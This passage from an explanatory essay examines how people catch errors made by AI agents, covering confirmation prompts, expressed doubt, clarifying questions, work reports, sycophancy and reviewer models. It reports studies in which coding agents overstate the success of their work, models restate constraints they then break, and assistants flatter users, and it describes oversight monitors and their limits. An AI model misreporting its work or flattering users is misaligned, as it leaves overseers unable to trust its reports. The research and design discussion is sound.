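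Accountability is a burden for people who take it seriously. One software engineer interviewed for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026) had to work harder with AI and read its output "line by line", because "I'm accountable for it". *When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the hidden work of verification among users of AI coding assistants and linked it to stress and fatigue, according to CHI 2026 map, a site that reviews conference papers. If tired people also check less well, making users check more could undo some of the benefit.

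Checking can also use up the time the assistant saved. Patrick Hall of George Washington University gave American Banker the hypothetical example of an agent that prepares loan documents in three minutes and a person who then spends 11 hours verifying them.

### Choosing when to interrupt

Users who are constantly asked to confirm commands approve one that deletes files in the same way as one that lists them. Buçinca and colleagues suggested using the strongest interventions only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision substantially.

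The benefit could be large. In the earlier example, one command in 1,000 was dangerous. Suppose a filter shows the user 89 percent of the dangerous commands and 1 percent of the harmless ones. Out of 100,000 commands, she sees 89 dangerous and 999 harmless ones, or about 12 prompts for each dangerous command instead of 1,000. If she refuses just 15 percent of the dangerous commands she sees, she stops as many as Anthropic's testers would have stopped by answering every prompt. However, the other 11 dangerous commands run without her seeing them.

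People may not read the remaining prompts carefully. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts. Showing fewer prompts may therefore not be enough, and the important ones may also have to look different or ask a specific question. UXmatters' *Designing for Doubt* (2026) gives the example of a pricing tool that shows it used the second-quarter discount schedule and asks whether that applies to this customer. The user has to think about the customer to answer sensibly.

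UXmatters also recommends adding more friction when the AI's confidence is low. This is easy to implement, but it misses the errors the AI makes with high confidence, which users are least likely to suspect. The stakes are a better trigger because they don't depend on the AI's confidence. For example, a bank could require a second look at every loan above a certain amount.

Irreversibility is also a good trigger for a check, since an error does less harm when discovered late if people can still undo it. Auto mode uses this trigger, and returns to manual approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

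For reversible work, the question is how often to stop. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) notes that most current agents run from start to finish and leave the user to inspect the result. A simple model (not the paper's own) shows the trade-off. Let *c* be the time a check takes, *e* the share of steps that go wrong, and *t* the time it takes to redo a step. If each check finds every error and the agent has to redo everything after the mistake, the best number of steps between checks is about

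*k* = √(2*c* / (*e* × *t*)).

If a check takes two minutes, each step takes one minute and 1 percent of steps contain an error, the user should check every 20 steps. An agent with a quarter of that error rate still needs a check every 40 steps, which is half as often. The formula does not apply to irreversible actions, which the user needs to check beforehand.

Weak tests are another reason to involve a person. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a theoretical paper, argues that an agent can correct much of its own work when software can check the result, but that a person has to review even routine work when it can't. But weak tests are hard to recognise. Test quality is commonly measured by the share of a program's lines that the tests run. In the billing task from *Looks Fine to Me*, the faulty code ignored refunds. Tests without a refund could still run every line of such code, because the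 line to subtract refunds is missing. The measure could then reach 100 percent and trigger no review. A better trigger would be a requirement that no test covers, which Dissanayake and colleagues proposed highlighting.

None of these triggers would necessarily stop the agent that used press releases in a financial report, because it didn't delete anything or fail a test. The client could have required the agent to get her approval before using unaudited figures. But an agent that doesn't notice it is breaking this rule won't ask, so a separate check would have to recognise unaudited figures.

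## What the assistant itself can say about its errors

Developers can also train the assistant to express doubt, ask questions, report what it left undone or disagree with the user, or they can tell it to do so in standing instructions that it reads before every conversation. In one experiment, clarifying questions seem to have made errors harder to catch, although all of these habits sound as if they should help.

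### Expressing doubt

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran one of the first large tests of AI answers that express doubt in words. They gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong half the time. For one group, a randomly chosen half of the answers began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like". For another, a randomly chosen half began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

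| What people saw | Correct when AI was wrong | Correct when AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 64.7% | 77.9% |
| AI that never expressed doubt | 33.0% | 88.5% |
| First-person group, answer without doubt | 43.6% | 92.2% |
| First-person group, answer with doubt | 52.0% | 89.2% |
| Impersonal group, answer without doubt | 32.8% | 94.8% |
| Impersonal group, answer with doubt | 48.0% | 83.1% |

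Overall accuracy was 63.9 percent in the group whose AI never expressed doubt and 72.8 percent in the first-person group. The impersonal group scored 67.9 percent, which was not significantly better than the group whose AI never expressed doubt. People without AI did best, at 74.2 percent.

The phrases of doubt appeared at random, so people could not use them to identify the wrong answers. They helped because they made people rely less on an AI search engine that was wrong half of the time. First-person doubt even seems to have made people warier of answers that came without it. In the first-person group, doubt raised people's accuracy by 8.4 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. If those effects stayed the same with a better AI, adding doubt at random would lower overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74 percent of the time.

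The first-person phrases also made people less willing to use the system. They rated their willingness at 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 when the system expressed no doubt. The impersonal phrases did not have this effect.

Small differences in wording can greatly change how often people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable*, a 2024 paper, measured this rate for answers with different openings. It was 4 percent for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84 percent for "I'm pretty confident it's". A developer who chooses such phrases by how they sound could easily convey much more confidence than intended.

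### When doubt carries information

An assistant is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. Calibration isn't enough to show a user where to look, though. Suppose that two assistants each answer 100 questions and get 10 wrong. (These numbers are invented.)

| Assistant | Stated confidence | Answers | Wrong |
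|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97.5% | 80 | 2 |
| A | 60% | 20 | 8 |
| B | 90% | 100 | 10 |

Both are perfectly calibrated. A user of assistant A who checks only the 20 doubtful answers can find eight of the 10 errors. If she checks 20 of assistant B's answers, she has to pick them at random and will find two errors on average.

Bayes' theorem gives the same result. A warning multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by

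P(warning | wrong) / P(warning | right).

Assistant A expresses low confidence in 8 of its 10 wrong answers and 12 of its 90 right ones. Low confidence is therefore 6 times as likely on a wrong answer as on a right one, and it raises the odds of an error from 1:9 to 6:9. A warning that appears on every answer leaves the odds at 1:9, because it is equally likely on wrong and right answers. Many chat windows display such a warning, a standing notice that AI can make mistakes. It may remind a new user to be careful, but it can't help her decide which answer to check.

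Assistant A also has a drawback. The analyst, for whom checking is worthwhile only above an error rate of 3.3 percent, would sensibly skip its 80 confident answers and miss the two errors among them.

Real models are often closer to assistant B, and overconfident as well. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models' stated confidence averaged 94 percent regardless of the quality of their explanations. It also describes Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, a training method that improved the match between a model's hedging and its actual uncertainty. Another approach rewrites the model's answers without changing the model. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses a list of hedging phrases, with estimates of how much confidence each conveys. A language model then rewrites the answer to fit the phrases for the desired level of confidence. This can correct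 the tone, but the hedging is only as accurate as the confidence estimate it is based on.

A newer experiment, by Villavicencio and colleagues, used a model's own estimates of uncertainty instead of random doubt. One group saw a single uncertainty score for each medical answer, displayed as a bar. They got 61.7 percent of the questions right, compared with 65.7 percent for people who saw no score, a difference that was not significant. The scores did make people less confident in their own answers, so people evidently noticed them. Perhaps accuracy did not improve because the scores were a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

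### Asking before acting

A clarifying question can prevent an error that the user would otherwise have to catch. According to The Decoder, Claude Code stops to ask questions during complex tasks more often than people interrupt it.

Deciding when to ask for clarification is difficult. *LHAW* (2026) tested agents on long tasks with missing information. In runs where the models asked at least one question, GPT-5.2 asked for too much clarification 38 percent of the time, and Gemini models asked for too little 31 percent of the time. The most common fault was packing several questions into one. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studied which missing details most affect success on software tasks and which ones users can supply. It then used rewards based on both to train a separate module to write clarifying questions.

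*AM-Bench* (2026) estimated how much agents would gain if they received the information they asked for. Success rates would rise by about 15 points when the goal was unclear, 8 points when background information was unclear, and only 3 points when a constraint was unclear. Answers about goals made runs longer, by about 17,800 tokens when the goal was missing altogether, while answers about background information made runs shorter on average.

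These estimates don't account for how the questions affect the user. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people judged an assistant's plans for everyday decisions. In one scenario, the user needed a smart lock installed within a week. The assistant might ask whether she wanted to install it herself, then recommend a lock that met that preference but would take two weeks to arrive. Each participant judged one correct plan and two that broke a stated requirement. Half answered two questions before each plan, and the other half answered none.

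| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct plan unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty plan unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Described the fault in a written request | 38% | 30% |
| Average time reading a plan | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

All of these differences were significant except the one in written descriptions of the fault. People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt less need to double-check, although their trust in the assistant did not differ significantly. They accepted 60 percent of the plans with a fault in a part they had been asked about, compared with 43 percent when the fault was elsewhere.

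Zheng and colleagues suggest that a part of the plan can feel settled once the assistant has asked about it and followed the answer. Alternatively, people may simply have liked plans that suited their preferences, and the study can't separate the two explanations. Either way, the assistant had shown that it understood the user's preferences, and people seem to have treated this as evidence that it had also met her deadline.

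The prepared faults were equally common with and without questions, so the experiment measured how much questions increase acceptance of faulty plans, but not how many errors they prevent. If people accept 52 percent of faulty plans instead of 39 percent, questions reduce the number of accepted faults only if they make faulty plans more than a quarter rarer. In *AM-Bench*, answers about unclear constraints would raise compliance by 4.5 points, to 30.1 percent, which makes violations only about 6 percent rarer. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but questions about goals look much more likely than questions about constraints to reduce accepted faults overall.

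Zheng and colleagues propose that the assistant ask another question after it answers, such as whether the proposed schedule meets the user's deadline. They also suggest that the system run extra checks on the parts of the answer it has asked about, because users are least likely to question those parts.

### Restating the task

An agent can restate the goal and constraints before it starts, so that the user can correct a misreading. This works only if the restatement shows how the agent interpreted the request, but the coding agent in the invoice example only repeated the developer's ambiguous word "amount".

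Restating the constraints during a long task is mainly meant to help the model. In one version of the planning test *AdaPlanBench* (2026), software added an updated list of every constraint disclosed so far to the agent's input at each turn. Because software maintains the list, no constraint is lost from it when the agent summarises its history. But the list takes up space in every input, and repetition may not be enough. When Laban and colleagues had a simulated user repeat all the requirements at the end of a conversation, GPT-4o recovered only part of the accuracy it had lost.

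A model may also restate a constraint correctly and still break it. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) calls this *knows-but-violates*. In its test, models revise a proposal over several turns, sometimes while a simulated user pushes for something more novel. A run counts as knows-but-violates if the model can restate the constraints with at least 80 percent accuracy but its final proposal stretches or breaks one.

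So restating an instruction at the end of a job can mislead the user. If the agent with the financial report writes "using only audited figures, as requested" above a table of press-release numbers, the client has less reason to check the table than if the agent had written nothing.

### Reporting what was not done

Coding agents' reports on their own work often contain false or unsupported claims, even when nobody has challenged the reports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examined 435 unchallenged reports and found at least one such claim in 37 percent of them. In a separate set of claims that agents had retracted after a user objected, 69 percent overstated the success of the work.

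In one session, a user asked an agent to fix errors about missing database tables. The agent added code and reported that it "ensures tables exist", but had not established that the code worked. The agent re-examined the code only after the user restarted the server and the same errors appeared. It then found that the code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment.

Sorting out such claims took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.7 minutes of the agent's time, not counting the time the user spent reading and typing.

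A more honest report would separate what the agent changed, what it tested and what it did not test. In the billing task from *Looks Fine to Me*, the agent could have written, "The supplied tests pass. None of them includes a refund." But an agent that recognised refunds mattered might have handled them correctly. A stock line such as "I have not tested every edge case" would be no more useful than a warning on every answer.

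In December 2025, OpenAI presented work on training models to confess when they have departed from their instructions. If a model loses reward whenever it admits to bad work, it will learn to admit less, so training has to reward an accurate confession even when the work is poor. Even an honest confession would cover only the departures that the model can detect, so it could reveal that an agent skipped a test but probably not that it had misread "amount".

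### Disagreeing with the user

Instructions can make a model much less sycophantic. Naveed and Fain told GPT-5.4-mini to judge claims on their merits and to hold its position under pushback unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason. The model then kept more of its correct answers. On one set of two-choice opinion questions, it also sided with the user 54.8 percent of the time, down from 71.7 percent, where 50 percent would mean that the user's opinion made no difference. Training can work too. Anthropic used it to halve Claude's rate of sycophancy in relationship guidance.

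People who discussed policy with the less agreeable version rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the unmodified model, and their trust at 3.73, compared with 4.26. Opinions changed about as often with either version. People's confidence fell in 13.9 percent of discussions with the less agreeable version, compared with 3.6 percent with the unmodified model, though the evidence for this difference was borderline after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

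Participants talked to the modified model at least as much as to the unmodified one, averaging 3.57 exchanges per discussion compared with 3.38. But this is weak evidence of whether they would keep using it, because they were paid, had to complete a required number of exchanges, and couldn't switch to another assistant. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to an approving AI and trusted its competence and integrity more. But some ChatGPT users have switched to a competitor because ChatGPT flattered them.

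People may accept disagreement more easily when they can see that it helps. In the debugging study by Bo and colleagues, students could see performance figures for their programs. They thought the corrective chatbot offered more alternative ideas, and they felt more engaged in the task when using it. Users discussing policy or a quarrel with a friend have no such figures to show them that the less agreeable answer was better.

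### Self-checks and second models

Many agents check their work before declaring a task complete. This can catch slips, such as a malformed command or a failed test. It helps much less with misunderstandings, because the agent may check its work against the same misreading. If the agent in the invoice example tests its own code, it will probably confirm that each line is correctly rounded to the cent, which gives the developer a second false reason to accept the work.

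Models may also be too lenient with their own work. Epoch AI (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that models preferred their own output to better human work. An agent that compares its draft with a stronger one may therefore keep its own.

A second model doesn't see the first one's conversation, so it is less likely to repeat a misreading that developed there. It will still miss some of the first model's errors, because different models make some of the same ones. It also needs evidence that the first model did not write, such as the original scan descriptions in Shin's test.

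Yang and colleagues built a reviewer of this kind, FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to compare an agent's report with the record of its work. They tested it on 419 reports against a simpler reviewer that used the same model and records but received only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. FaithDetector scored 93 percent and the simpler reviewer about 80 percent on macro-F1, which combines missed errors and false alarms and weights faithful and unfaithful reports equally.

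FaithDetector's advantage came from guidance on what to look for, such as a test that covered less than the report implied. The people in *Looks Fine to Me* likewise did better when they examined a specific risk than when they checked in general. However, the same researchers wrote the guidance and labelled the reports, so part of the advantage may be that FaithDetector had learned their definition of an unfaithful claim. FaithDetector also judges only whether the report matches the record, so it would pass a truthful report of work based on a misreading of the request.

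The reviewer has to compare the work with the user's original words to catch a misreading, preferably before the agent has finished. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a second agent that watches the work in progress and learns to detect and correct drift through reinforcement learning. An earlier supervisor of this type mainly handled easier problems, such as errors and repeated actions. Constant supervision means running a second model throughout the job, and each false alarm could push sound work off course.

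Anthropic has also trained Claude to translate its internal activity into readable text and runs monitors based on such tools. But Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that they were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
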